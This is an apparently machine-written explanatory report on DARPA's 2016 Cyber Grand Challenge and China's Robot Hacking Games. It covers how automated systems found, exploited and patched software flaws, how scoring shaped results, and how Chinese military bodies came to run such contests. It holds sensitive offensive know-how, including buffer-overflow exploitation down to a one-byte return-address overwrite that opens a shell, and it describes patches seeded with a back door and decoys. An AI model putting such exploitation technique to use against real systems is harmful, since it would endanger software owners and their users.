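# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge and China's Robot Hacking Games as precedents for automated cyber offense

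## What was the Cyber Grand Challenge, and how did its machines work?

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a hacking contest in which machines, without human help, found flaws in software, exploited them and repaired them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched it in 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Seven machines competed in the final, and Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won. Starting in 2017, Chinese organizers copied the format in their Robot Hacking Games. The two contests provide an early public record of how well machines could attack software on their own.

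A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change that removes or blocks it. Many vulnerabilities are mistakes in how a program handles memory. For example, a program might set aside 20 bytes for a user's name but never check the length, so a longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

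Finding such mistakes took skilled people a long time, because a mistake can sit anywhere in millions of lines of code and do nothing until one unusual input arrives. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years and left about half a million secure servers open to theft, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The work was also expensive. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor and co-founder of ForAllSecure, describes an expert who earned $145,000 at a 2016 contest for three working exploits against web browsers. Brumley compares this with a study in which Mayhem searched 37,391 programs for the Debian operating system and produced exploits for $21 each. The prices aren't directly comparable, since the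 expert broke some of the best-defended software in the world and Mayhem took whatever it could find, but no team of people could have read through that many programs.

DARPA modeled its contest on capture the flag, a game that hackers play at conferences such as DEF CON in Las Vegas. Each team runs a server with an identical set of programs that no team has seen before, and each server holds secret data, the "flags". A team that finds a flaw in its own copy can patch it and use the same flaw to break into rivals' servers. Switching the programs off would be a perfect defense, so a referee keeps sending ordinary requests and penalizes any team whose programs respond wrongly or slowly, according to *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's brochure for the final.

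### The contest

DARPA said it wanted machines for defense, which would find and patch flaws before an adversary could use them. But capture the flag rewards breaking into a rival's programs, so a serious entrant also had to build software that could attack.

*A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) counts 104 teams at the start and 28 in the qualifying round of June 3, 2015, when the organizers released 131 programs and gave the machines 24 hours. Each machine worked alone, and any input that crashed a program counted as proof of a flaw. Finding flaws did not guarantee one of the seven places in the final. A machine from the security firm Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in 65 of the programs and rewrote 94, but came ninth, according to the firm's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015). *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) recounts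 that one of the best crash finders, which it does not name, missed the final because its patches performed badly.

For the final, DARPA gave each team 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores and put the racks on a stage, cut off from all outside networks. A robotic arm carried data out on Blu-ray discs, and the machines' builders watched from couches. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official archive, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

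The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA built for the contest. An ordinary program relies on its operating system for services such as opening a file or sending data, and many analysis tools have to imitate each of those services. Linux has more than 300 of them, while DECREE had only seven and no files at all. Team Shellphish, which built Mechanical Phish, thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest feasible (*Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017). DECREE also provided some safety. *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by GrammaTech, one of the two partners behind Xandra, points out that an attack system built for DECREE would be useless if it escaped.

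This limits what one can infer about real software more for some components than for others. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) reports that the vast majority of Cyberdyne, the Trail of Bits machine, could be reused to hunt for bugs in Linux programs. Patching transferred less well, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their own patching tool would work satisfactorily on large or complex programs.

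The 82 programs in the final were small network services, such as an email server, and their authors planted at least one flaw in each. The machines received only the compiled programs, which are the raw instructions a processor runs, and not the source code a programmer would read. LegitBS's *Building a Challenge Binary* required authors to supply a working proof of every planted flaw and, for every program, a generator able to produce at least a million different legitimate requests. Some programs recreated real flaws from the past. One reproduced the flaw behind the SQL Slammer worm, and a practice program hid a well-known Windows vulnerability behind a complicated precondition, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of released samples* describes.

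Instead of attacking a rival directly, each machine sent its exploit, a small program called a proof of vulnerability (PoV), to the referee, which ran it against the rival's copy of the target program. A PoV could succeed in two ways. The first was to crash the target while placing values the referee had just specified in two of the processor's registers, including the one that tells the processor which instruction to run next. The PoV had to control at least 20 bits in each register. Random values would match both sets of bits about once in a trillion attempts, so a success showed real control over the target. The second way was to read four consecutive bytes from a page of memory that the system had filled with random data. A successful PoV did no harm beyond crashing a test program or leaking a few random bytes.

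Patches also went through the referee. A newly patched program was out of play for one round, and every rival could download the new version and look for holes in it. Alex Rebert, the captain of the ForAllSecure team, explains in Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that if patches had been secret, nobody could have told a sound repair from one that rivals had not seen.

### Two ways to find a crash

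A cyber reasoning system takes a compiled program and produces an exploit and a patched version. Mayhem first translated the machine code into an intermediate language that was easier to analyze. It then searched for inputs that crash the program, since a crash often means that outside data has reached a part of memory where it shouldn't be.

Fuzzing takes relatively little computation. A fuzzer runs the program on an input, alters the input slightly, and runs it again, repeating this very quickly. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input runs. They keep inputs that reach new code for further alteration and discard the rest. Several finalists, including Mechanical Phish and Xandra, built on the same free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL).

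Symbolic execution replaces the trial runs with algebra. It treats the input as an unknown and follows the program instruction by instruction, keeping every quantity as an expression in that unknown. At a branch, where the program goes one way if condition *e* holds and another if it does not, the analysis splits. If *f* is the formula for everything that had to be true to reach the branch, the two continuations carry the formulas *f* ∧ *e* ("*f* and *e*") and *f* ∧ ¬*e* ("*f* and not *e*"). Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues call such a formula the path formula in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, the paper on the original research version. A constraint solver, a general-purpose program for solving such formulas, then either produces an input that satisfies the formula or reports that none exists.

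A toy program shows the difference. It reads a 4-byte number *x* and behaves perfectly unless *x* is 1,234,567,890, in which case it crashes. Four bytes can hold 2³², or 4,294,967,296, different values, so a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Goodman and Dinaburg put the speed of one process of their fuzzer at about a million runs an hour. At that rate 4.3 billion runs take 179 days, or nearly three and a half hours with one process on each of a finalist's 1,280 cores, in a contest that guaranteed each program only ten rounds of play, about an hour. Recording code coverage does not help, because every wrong guess takes the same path and a near miss looks like any other miss. (If the program compared the number one byte at a time, each correct byte would open new code, and something like a thousand well-aimed guesses would do.)

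Symbolic execution reaches the comparison once and records *x* = 1,234,567,890 as the condition for the branch that crashes, and the solver returns the answer. Arithmetic before the comparison adds little difficulty. If the program first added 17 to the field, the formula would be *x* + 17 = 1,234,567,890 and the solver would return 1,234,567,873. A ForAllSecure engineer whom Vamosi interviewed likewise contrasted guessing quickly with solving the equation.

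Symbolic execution alone scales poorly because each branch can double the number of paths. Ten branches in a row can produce 1,024 paths, and 32 can produce 2³², the same 4.3 billion that made guessing impractical. A loop that examines an input byte by byte can also add a path with every pass, and exploits often run to hundreds or thousands of bytes. This growth is called path explosion. The early Mayhem managed path explosion without eliminating it. It split at branches until memory ran short, then saved unfinished paths as checkpoints and returned to them later, so it avoided both running out of memory and starting every path from the beginning.

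Fuzzing can explore large programs but gets stuck at narrow checks, whereas symbolic execution can pass those checks but bogs down in large programs. Mechanical Phish combined the two in a tool called Driller, which ran AFL first. The symbolic engine then retraced only the inputs that AFL had marked as interesting. Wherever it found a side of a branch that no input had yet taken, it solved for an input that would take it and passed that input back to AFL. In the toy program, AFL would supply any ordinary number, and the engine would find the untried side of the comparison and use a single query to solve for an input that reaches it.

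Mayhem ran a fuzzer and a symbolic executor together, with each feeding its results to the other. Brumley says that fuzzing found 67% of the bugs in the final tally and symbolic execution found 33%. He warns against using these figures to rank the techniques, because the symbolic executor often reached a promising stretch of code where the fuzzer then found the bug. The team specialized in symbolic execution when it entered the contest, and Brumley says it had been a mistake to look for the best single technique.

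Xandra's builders put unusual effort into using the legitimate traffic that the referee sent to every server. Recordings of this traffic make excellent starting points for a fuzzer, but many didn't work when replayed. For example, a program would issue a random login code, and a replay with the old code got only an error message. Xandra looked for text that the server had sent and the user had repeated, and replaced it with the corresponding text from the new session. Mechanical Phish took a blunter approach, fixing the random numbers during fuzzing and dealing with real ones only at the exploit stage.

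### From a crash to a proof

A crash shows that a program has a bug, but a PoV must also show that an attacker can control the crash. In the earlier example of the 20-byte name, the four bytes after the name typically hold the address to which the program returns after handling it. When a fuzzer produces an overlong name, the program jumps to a meaningless address and crashes. Symbolic execution retraces the crashing run and establishes that the return address equals bytes 21 to 24 of the input. The system then adds equations that require those bytes to equal the address the attacker wants, along with the conditions for reaching that point, and a solver looks for an input that satisfies them all. In Mayhem, these combined constraints are called the exploitability formula, and any solution to it is a working exploit by construction.

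Mechanical Phish applied a fixed list of recipes for exploiting particular kinds of crash. Besides its symbolic engine, it had a much cruder tool that changed one input byte at a time and recorded which registers changed. This tool was faster and still worked when the symbolic engine had a bug. A third component traced secret data through programs that leaked it without crashing. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the recipes had limits. A human attacker will often use other functions of a program to arrange its memory before triggering the flaw, but Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this. It relied on the fuzzer happening to find a crash in which everything was already in the right place.

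### Patching, and whether to bother

Mayhem made two kinds of patches. Hardening patches added general protections, which Brumley compares to seatbelts, to the whole program whether or not anyone had found a flaw. Crash-specific patches added a safety check where a particular bug occurred. Because a patch that breaks the program is worse than no patch, Mayhem generated regression tests from each program when it received it, then ran them on every candidate patch to compare behavior and speed with the original. It then had several tested versions of each program to choose from.

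A machine could also leave a flaw unpatched. Patching took the program out of play for a round, and a patch that slowed it by more than 5% lost further points, so patching a flaw that no rival would ever exploit only lowered the score. Mayhem estimated the danger from indirect signs. If it found a bug within seconds, it patched the program, because rivals had probably found the bug too. The team also exploited rivals' uncertainty about this danger. When Mayhem could crash a program but not take control of it, it sent the crashing input anyway, in the hope that a rival would waste a round on a patch.

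Mechanical Phish, by contrast, used wholly generic patches in the final, which drew on no knowledge of the particular flaw, and submitted them as soon as they were ready. Because rivals could download the patches, the team added code that froze a common analysis tool, along with a back door that would have let Mechanical Phish into the server of anyone who reused them. The freezing code also affected the organizers' own display system. Xandra, like Mayhem, combined general protections with repairs at individual crash sites. According to Davidson's breakdown, about 80% of Xandra's computing went to offense and 10% to defense.

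### Was it artificial intelligence?

Defense One (2016) described the contest as an exploration of artificial intelligence and automation, which was fair by the terminology of the time. The machines were engineered pipelines for program analysis. They did not use large language models, which are based on a neural network design from 2017. This distinguishes them from the entrants in DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which *SoK* (2026) analyzes as a contest in AI-driven discovery and patching.

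The teams' papers show little sign of machine learning, and neither Brumley nor Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe a trained model. The closest technique is evolutionary search. Cyberdyne, which the finalist Deep Red used to find bugs, ran a genetic algorithm, which kept the inputs that reached new code and spliced them together. This improved the inputs for the program being tested but did not train a model that could be reused on the next one. Xandra had a module called "GameMaster AI", which, according to Davidson's diagram, selected patches, network rules and PoVs, submitted them, and withdrew them when necessary. Cyberdyne's symbolic engine ranked program states to explore using a formula that Goodman and Dinaburg say they found by trial and error.

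The machines relied on expertise that people had written into their code beforehand. Brumley gives the example of timing attacks, which human hackers invented and which infer a secret from how long a program takes to respond. A machine like Mayhem could look for such a weakness across all the world's software, but only after somebody had programmed it to.

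## What did the 2016 results show?

Mayhem won the final with 270,042 points, less than half of the 568,800 possible with perfect play. A machine that did nothing for all 96 rounds would have finished third, according to two separate estimates. The scoring rule explains much of this.

### The scoring rule and the price of a patch

The referee scored each program separately in each round. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, the scoring designers' own account, give the rule:

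score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability, scored from 0 to 1, measured how well and how fast a team's copy of the program still worked. Security was 2 if no rival exploited that copy during the round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one-sixth for each of the six rivals that the team's PoV worked against, up to 2.

A machine that kept a program running perfectly, kept everyone out and broke into all six rivals earned 400 points (1 × 2 × 2 × 100). One that left the program alone and attacked nobody earned 200 if nobody exploited it and 100 if somebody did. Breaking into one more rival for one round added at most a sixth of 200, or about 33 points.

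Whether to patch depended on how likely an attack was. If a rival exploits an unpatched program with probability *p* in a given round, the program's expected security score is 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. A perfect patch guarantees a security score of 2 but leaves availability at some value *a*, which gives 2*a*. This is higher than 2 − *p* only if *a* > 1 − *p*/2. At *p* = 0.2, availability has to stay above 0.9.

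That calculation leaves out the round in which a newly patched program was out of play and scored zero. With *n* rounds left, including the lost one, the condition becomes *a* > (1 − *p*/2) × *n*/(*n* − 1). For *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 10, the minimum number of rounds the contest guaranteed a program, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so a flawless patch would only break even.

Availability was also easy to lose. Programs could use 5% more running time or memory without penalty, but beyond that the score fell steeply. Many programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. To give patches some room, the organizers had padded every program with an embedded PDF and a pointless calculation over it. Teams noticed that they could remove the padding and use the freed time and memory for general hardening. Price and colleagues had wanted the penalty to push machines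 toward repairing the particular flaw, but they concede that it could not do so on small programs.

### The final scores

The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016), though DARPA did not confirm third place until August 7. Team Shellphish compiled the attack and defense figures below from the contest data. A flag is one successful attack on one rival in one round.

| Machine (team) | Points | Programs it exploited | Flags it captured | Programs on which rivals exploited it |
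|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 17 |

Skill at exploiting programs had little effect on the rankings. Mechanical Phish captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem but came third, while Jima captured only 22 flags in the whole contest and finished within 9% of the winner's score. Xandra exploited only four programs, but GrammaTech says it found its exploits very quickly, so each one could score in more rounds.

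The next day, Dave Aitel wrote on the mailing list of the security firm Immunity (2016) that the close scores meant all the teams had basically the same strategy and technology. The scores are weak evidence for that, because a machine could earn up to half the maximum just by keeping its programs running, and the number of programs each machine exploited ranged from two to 15.

Together, the machines exploited 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%. The figure is sometimes given as 20 of 87, including in *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), but that paper's introduction says 82, as do Price and colleagues, who helped run the contest. Each of the other 62 programs had a flaw planted by its author, who supplied a working proof of it, but no machine produced such a proof.

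Most of the flaws the machines exploited were stack overflows, like the overlong name in the earlier example, according to a message from Chris Eagle, one of the organizers, quoted in Auto (2017). Eagle counted only one legitimate exploit of the heap, the memory that a program sets aside for itself as it runs, and noted that every program managed its heap in a way the machines had never seen. In at least five of the 20 programs, the machines exploited flaws that the programmers had not intended.

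One impressive exception to the simple cases involved a program in the final that recreated crackaddr, a flaw in the Sendmail mail server that researchers had written papers about because automatic tools could not find it. DARPA's program manager, Mike Walker, told Communications of the ACM that a machine had found the flaw, worked out a path to it and proved it. Aitel called the recreation watered down. He thought problems of this difficulty, which only Mayhem and Mechanical Phish had solved, were probably close to the hardest these techniques could solve.

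Turning crashes into exploits was a bigger obstacle than finding them. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but turned only 15 into exploits. A stray line of code caused part of the shortfall by disabling exploitation of any target made up of several programs, and scheduling problems that the team never identified caused another part.

Mechanical Phish lost more points by patching. Its builders expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, and if *p* were that high, almost any working patch would be worthwhile. So the machine patched everything it could. It produced patches for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. It lost about 17,000 points just from the rounds when programs were out of play. Team Shellphish later recalculated the scores and found that the same machine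 would have earned 267,065 points and second place by never patching. It would have earned 271,506 points and first place by patching each program only after attacking it, on the assumption that rivals would soon copy the exploit.

Price and colleagues conclude that a machine should have waited until somebody exploited a program before patching it. Team Shellphish agree that this would have been ideal but found it very hard, because a crash caused by incoming traffic did not reliably mean that an exploit had worked.

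Machines also had little success attacking each other's patches, although every patch was public. Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. They did find that one team had added a decoy to most of its patched programs. It was an obvious overflow in code that could never run on the contest hardware, and several rivals wasted PoVs on it. Another team's PoVs went into an endless loop after scoring, which tied up the victim's processor and could slow its other programs.

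The order below first place depended partly on luck. For programs that no team had yet had time to patch, the referee's availability readings should have been equal for all teams, but the averages ranged from 0.9985 for Jima to 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish. Team Shellphish calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest readings would shift scores by 3.2%. That is more than the gap between any two adjacent teams from second place to sixth, but not enough to change Mayhem's win.

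### A machine that did nothing

The writer known as fuzyll (2016) used the score files DARPA released to calculate what an idle machine would have scored. The broadcast of the final had shown two contradictory scoring formulas, so fuzyll first had to reconstruct the rule. The reconstruction gives the same maximum and idle scores as the version Price and colleagues later published. In each round, the hypothetical machine received 200 points for every program in play, or 100 if any machine's PoV had succeeded against any rival's copy of that program in that round. Its total of 258,500 points would have placed third, behind Mayhem and Xandra and 4,048 points ahead of Mechanical Phish, and won $750,000.

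Team Shellphish made its own estimate using the harsher assumption that once any machine had exploited a program, the idle machine would lose points on that program in every later round. The idle machine would still have placed third, with 255,678 points.

fuzyll gives two caveats. The analysis trusts the organizers' scores without auditing them. And a machine may have sent a PoV only after every rival had patched, so that it failed against all of them and left no trace in the count, although it would have worked on an unpatched copy. Team Shellphish doubt that this happened often, since Mayhem patched only ten programs. Both estimates also assume perfect availability. If the idle machine had drawn the same low readings as Mechanical Phish, fuzyll's total would drop to about 254,000 and fourth place. An idle machine would have finished around third, then, and would certainly have beaten several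 of the real ones.

In the same data, attacks rarely succeeded. Counting each program once per round in play gives 1,422 cases, and the idle machine loses points in 259 of them, or 18%. Perfect patches on all 82 programs would have recovered at most 25,900 points and forfeited up to 16,400 in lost rounds. Patches that slowed or broke programs could easily have cancelled the gain.

Mayhem built its winning lead over this baseline early. After round 37 (the count starts at 0), it was 11,927 points ahead of the idle machine, and it had gained nearly all of that lead between rounds 7 and 26, about two hours of play. From round 38 its scores are almost identical to the baseline, and it finished 11,542 points ahead. fuzyll says that data was taking too long to reach Mayhem and that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. Team Shellphish say Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49.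 Xandra kept playing through the final 58 rounds but made up only 823 of the 8,829 points by which it trailed Mayhem.

In the qualifying round, a machine that returned the programs unchanged scored zero, because the referee ran the program authors' own proofs against every submission. In the final, a machine lost security points only if a rival attacked it successfully. fuzyll still thought the design was solid. The organizers wanted machines that could analyze a flaw well enough to both prove and repair it, and only a machine that did both could score consistently above the baseline. On this view, an idle machine did well because the problem was hard and the competing machines were incomplete.

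That argument reasonably justifies the contest as a test of attack, but it works less well for defense, which was DARPA's stated purpose. Because 62 programs were never exploited, the final could not show whether most of the patches would have stopped an attack. Price and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the program authors' proofs might have given teams more reason to defend and better shown how well they patched. They had left those proofs out because they were unlikely to work once a program had changed.

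### Mayhem against people

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest against 14 human teams. Walker had predicted that any finish but last would be shocking. Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, according to the final scores from LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the game. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winners, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP) from Carnegie Mellon, had 113,555.

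LegitBS say Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days. In *Robot Hacking Games*, a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Cary (2021) writes that Mayhem led some teams in the first ten hours before the humans overtook it. A machine can begin work on every new program at once, so an early lead is unsurprising.

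The conditions favored Mayhem in one respect, because DEF CON used the Cyber Grand Challenge platform that year, as PPP's captain explains in ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* Mayhem faced the kind of program it was built for, while the human teams had to adapt. The result shows that a machine could compete with expert teams for some hours on simplified software, but it is little evidence of how Mayhem would have fared against a web browser or an office network. The narrow gap to 14th place is also hard to interpret, since teams in this format can earn points by keeping programs running as well as by breaking in.

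Brumley saw the match from both sides, as Mayhem's co-creator and PPP's faculty mentor. At one point PPP suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could track a combination of branches and program states too complicated for a person to follow. *Rise of the HaCRS* describes the opposite problem, in which the machines had trouble determining what an application was for and so could not steer it into a vulnerable state. They did surprisingly well once people suggested inputs.

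### From 2016 to 2021

Several members of the Mechanical Phish team built on that observation. Their Human-assisted Cyber Reasoning System (HaCRS) ran on its own until it got stuck, then sent people small tasks in which they used a program to produce inputs that the system could vary further. Many of them came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for piecework, and they needed no hacking skill. On 85 programs written for DARPA's operating system, HaCRS found 36 bugs alone and 56 with non-expert help.

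ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a product for testing software. According to Simonite's 2020 *WIRED* article, *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon*, Brumley set aside its offensive abilities because he thought defense was more important. The governments of China and Israel had offered contracts, but the company chose to work with the US military. In an early trial, Mayhem took minutes to find a vulnerability in the control software of a passenger plane that also had a military version, and the manufacturer fixed it. In May 2020 the Pentagon awarded the company $45 million to spread Mayhem across the armed forces. The budget for the whole Cyber Grand Challenge was $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM.

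The product kept the two search methods from 2016, fuzzing and symbolic execution, and worked only on Linux programs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used it to find an image that crashed its photo-resizing software. Ruoyu Wang, a member of the Mechanical Phish team, told Simonite that such tools could not help much with complex internet services and could not detect when they had hit a barrier. Goodman and Dinaburg report that Cyberdyne, the Trail of Bits bug finder from the contest, was later used in commercial code audits. Team Shellphish published all the code of Mechanical Phish.

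DARPA never planned a second Cyber Grand Challenge. According to Cary, the agency uses grand challenges to spur a field once, and it then moved automated exploitation and patching into separate programs. Cary names three: Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), which paired machines with human analysts and on which Wang worked; Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS); and Assured Micropatching. This left no public event that required anyone to make the parts work together.

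Cary judged in 2021 that nobody had deployed the full cycle of finding, exploiting and patching bugs as one product. Organizations used the parts separately, mostly to find bugs. They did not trust machines to patch software unsupervised, and most exploits still needed manual work. Mechanical Phish had to withdraw more than a fifth of its patches in the final, on programs far simpler than commercial software, which gives some grounds for the distrust. Cary's judgment covers only what is publicly known, so it leaves out any classified offensive work.

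## What are China's Robot Hacking Games, and what did Cary's report establish?

The Robot Hacking Games (RHG) are Chinese contests in which cyber reasoning systems attack prepared programs. DARPA held only one final, but Chinese organizers held at least seven contests between 2017 and 2021, or at least a dozen counting preliminary rounds. Cary argued in 2021 that the contests let China's military and intelligence services identify the best tools and people for automated hacking, and that these services would probably use both. There is good evidence that the contests took place and that military bodies came to run some of them, but much less evidence about what state hackers gained.

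### From Las Vegas to Wuhan

Chinese officials and industry magazines began following the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014. That year, President Xi Jinping set the goal of making China a "cyber powerhouse" (网络强国). Cary considers the term deliberately vague and says officials then wrote strategy documents to define it in technical terms.

One of those officials was Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Xu was the lead author of the "Internet+" plan for artificial intelligence. The 2021 report dates the plan to 2015, but *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) dates it to May 2016. In Cary's account, three events of 2016 and 2017 shaped Xu's thinking. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. A few months later, Mayhem briefly led some of the human teams at DEF CON before finishing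 last. Then the WannaCry ransomware spread through networks worldwide, including in China.

In a 2017 article on what China could learn from American work on automated attack and defense, Xu called Mayhem's performance the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". The comparison overstates what Mayhem did, since AlphaGo won its match. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2018) also linked automated hacking to AlphaGo in *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking*, which surveyed the techniques behind cyber reasoning systems and argued that further progress would depend on the kind of machine learning that had worked for AlphaGo. They saw obstacles to this, since most learning methods worked on source code, not compiled programs, and researchers had no large public dataset of vulnerabilities to train on.

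Xu urged China to speed up work on "autonomous repair and offensive and defensive robots", and Cary traces this recommendation into two national plans, though the connection is loose. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan came out at about the same time as Xu's article, and the passage Cary quotes from it calls only for more research on AI and cybersecurity in general. The second plan, for 2018 to 2020, is closer to Xu's recommendation because it lists vulnerability discovery as a use for AI, along with security testing, threat warning, attack detection and emergency response. Neither passage mentions automatic exploitation, automatic patching or contests.

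Both passages are also about AI, and Cary notes in an endnote that neither country's contests used machine learning or anything else most experts would call AI. So the plans are evidence that the government wanted to automate parts of security work, but not that it had ordered machines like those that competed.

### The contests from 2017 to 2021

The first contest, the International Robot Hacking Game, took place in Wuhan in 2017. Its organizers imitated the final in Las Vegas down to the colored lights and team logos on the server racks. Twenty-two teams entered. According to announcements that Cary cites, the winner was Halfbit, a team from the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) National University of Defense Technology, and a team from Zhejiang University took a third prize. A person familiar with the event told Cary that another Chinese team, which didn't win, had copied code published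 by a participant in the American contest.

Only three teams came from abroad, one each from the United States, Ukraine and Russia. Cary writes that one of them had been a finalist in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and that the PLA university's machine beat it, but an endnote shows that this is an inference. The American team, Highlander, came from the University of California, Riverside, and no team in DARPA's contest had used that name. Cary linked the team to the contest through the CV of a Riverside researcher who had taken part in it, but found no source directly confirming that this person led Highlander. Even if the person did, the team may have brought a different machine. The result is therefore poor evidence that Chinese systems had overtaken American ones.

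Three government bodies supervised the Wuhan contest: the Ministry of Education, the Cyberspace Administration and the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The 13th Bureau handles general cybersecurity for government agencies, but some of its regional offices also run hacking operations with local state security bureaus. Cary could not tell which role explained the 13th Bureau's interest in the contests. It steered the first three with the Ministry of Education and hosted none after late 2018.

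Military bodies then took a larger part. In 2019 the PLA Information Engineering University, which belonged to the part of the PLA responsible for military hacking, helped oversee the third Qiangwang Cup, a national hacking competition that included an AI challenge. In 2021 a laboratory for information system security managed the Zongheng Cup. Cary places this laboratory under the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons development. He treats the affiliation as settled in the main text, but in the endnote he infers it in several steps. A 2015 paper listed both the laboratory and a Beijing research institute as employers of three of its authors, a media outlet placed the institute under the PLA's armaments department as of 2016, and that department later became the Equipment Development Department. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on each of these steps being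 correct.

The Zongheng Cup also tried a mixed format, in which an automated system supported two people in a three-against-three game of capture the flag. DARPA was exploring the same idea in its CHESS program.

Government policy kept prizes small. Winners received around $50,000, compared with $250,000 at private-sector contests and the $2 million that Mayhem won. In a 2018 notice on hacking contests, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, banned using high-value prizes to attract entrants. According to Cary and Benincasa, the two bodies also repeated that hackers needed police permission to compete abroad and required the disclosure of vulnerabilities to "public security and other relevant departments". A 2021 regulation extended mandatory reporting to industry.

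The reporting rule matters most at contests such as the Tianfu Cup, where people demonstrate zero-days in commercial products. It matters less in a robot contest, because a flaw planted in a practice program exists nowhere else. The notice's final clause encouraged the relevant ministries to promote contests, and Cary and Benincasa consider it the most important clause for the spread of contests.

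### What the machines had to do

Little is public about scoring or targets. *RHG & AutoPwn Robot*, a set of notes from 2021 by the contestant 0xaww, describes how a machine played. The machine ran on a powerful server, which the organizers disconnected from the players' own computers before play. From then on, it sent the contest platform a regular signal to show that it was still running, fetched the list of targets, downloaded the programs and submitted answers. To score, it had to break into a copy of the program running on a target machine and read its flag. A round lasted about an hour.

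None of these four exchanges involves a patch, so the format in these notes tested only attack. Cary writes that the 2017 contest tested automated patching as well as discovery and exploitation, and it may have. A sample message from the platform is dated March 28, 2021, two days before the security company Qi An Xin announced the winner of the robot contest at the Zongheng Cup, so the notes probably describe that event or a rehearsal for it. If so, the 2021 format left out decisions about when to patch, which had strongly affected the ranking in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge.

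AutoPwn, a related contest run by the internet company Baidu, required even less in the event 0xaww describes. A machine scored by submitting an input that crashed the target, much as in DARPA's qualifying round.

0xaww's machine fuzzed programs with AFL, as several finalists had in 2016, and relied mainly on a free tool called Zeratool to write exploits. Zeratool had trouble with programs whose builders had removed the function names, since it could then run into path explosion. 0xaww also recommends a cruder method, collecting exploit scripts from past contests and trying them all. This often worked surprisingly well because so many organizers reused old problems. A high score is therefore not proof that a machine could find a new flaw, since it may have scored by reusing known exploits.

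The problems could also be very simple. *2024 武数杯 RHG* (Werqy3, 2024) gives solutions to six problems from a late-2024 contest that used the RHG name. One program sets aside 104 bytes for the user's input but accepts 109. The five extra bytes overwrite a four-byte saved value and the first byte of the return address. Changing that one byte of the address is enough to send the program to a function that opens a command shell, which would let an attacker run commands. In another problem the user gets a shell by typing −2, and in a third by typing 0.

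These exercises are far easier than the network services written for the Cyber Grand Challenge. Werqy3's solutions are scripts written by people, and it is unclear whether the event admitted only machines. One minor contest is also weak evidence of what the best Chinese teams could do, but it does show that the RHG label alone does not guarantee a demanding test.

### Contests after 2021

Cary and Benincasa counted 129 different hacking contests in China since 2004, 54 of them annual. Almost all were for human competitors. They found a robot contest within the Ministry of Public Security's Wangding Cup, the largest annual contest in their data. A ministry periodical lists vulnerability discovery, exploitation and patching among the cup's events and mentions the use of AI in the robot contest. Cary and Benincasa take this as a sign of China's commitment to developing and deploying such tools.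 The contest supports the claim about development, but it cannot show deployment.

By 2025 at least one Chinese contest had moved to large language models. According to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025), 238 teams, with 518 participants in all, entered a seven-day, 14-stage Tencent Cloud contest in which agents built on these models had to carry out fully automated attacks. The university describes it as China's first AI-focused contest in penetration, meaning authorized break-ins. That description leaves out eight years of robot contests, which makes sense if, as Cary noted, the earlier machines were not AI in the usual sense. The university gives no scores and does not identify the targets.

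### How well the evidence supports Cary's argument

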